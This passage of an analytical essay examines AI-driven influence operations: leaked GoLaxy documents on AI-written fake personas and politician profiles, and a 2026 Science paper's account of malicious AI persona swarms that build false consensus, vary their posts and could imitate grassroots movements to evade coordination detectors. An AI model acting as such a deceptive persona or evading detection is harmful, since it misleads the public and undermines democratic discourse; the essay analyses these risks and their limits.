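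In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, of Vanderbilt University, publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state. The documents describe a system that gathers social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses AI to write posts for realistic fake personas. They mention work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied the account. The documents are good evidence that someone wants to combine records, prediction and persuasion in one system, but, like Cambridge Analytica's brochures, they are not evidence that the system works. The profiles of politicians are more worrying, because influencing a legislature requires reaching relatively few people.

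Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, expect the next step to be swarms of AI personas. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared aims while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and work across platforms. Older bots were detectable because they posted the same thing at the same time. A swarm's members could each sound different, join a local group months before they were needed, and test millions of variations on a message.

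The danger they stress most is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a few thousand fake community members could make a fringe opinion look common. Salganik and Watts's experiment with reversed download counts is some evidence that this can work, at least for songs that people did not feel strongly about. A swarm would not need an archive of private messages to do this, because it could learn a community's slang and quarrels by following its discussions.

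The paper presents these harms as conditional and names several things that could limit them. People may move to smaller groups or back to established news outlets, and platforms lose money if users leave in disgust. Detectors can look for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, although a swarm could learn to imitate a real grassroots movement. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the sequel to *AI as Normal Technology*, that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Both can be right, since the attempts are well documented but nobody has shown that they changed a result.

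A swarm would also have to reach people who did not already agree with its posts. The Russian accounts mostly failed to do this in 2016, because the users who saw their posts most were strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Trump.
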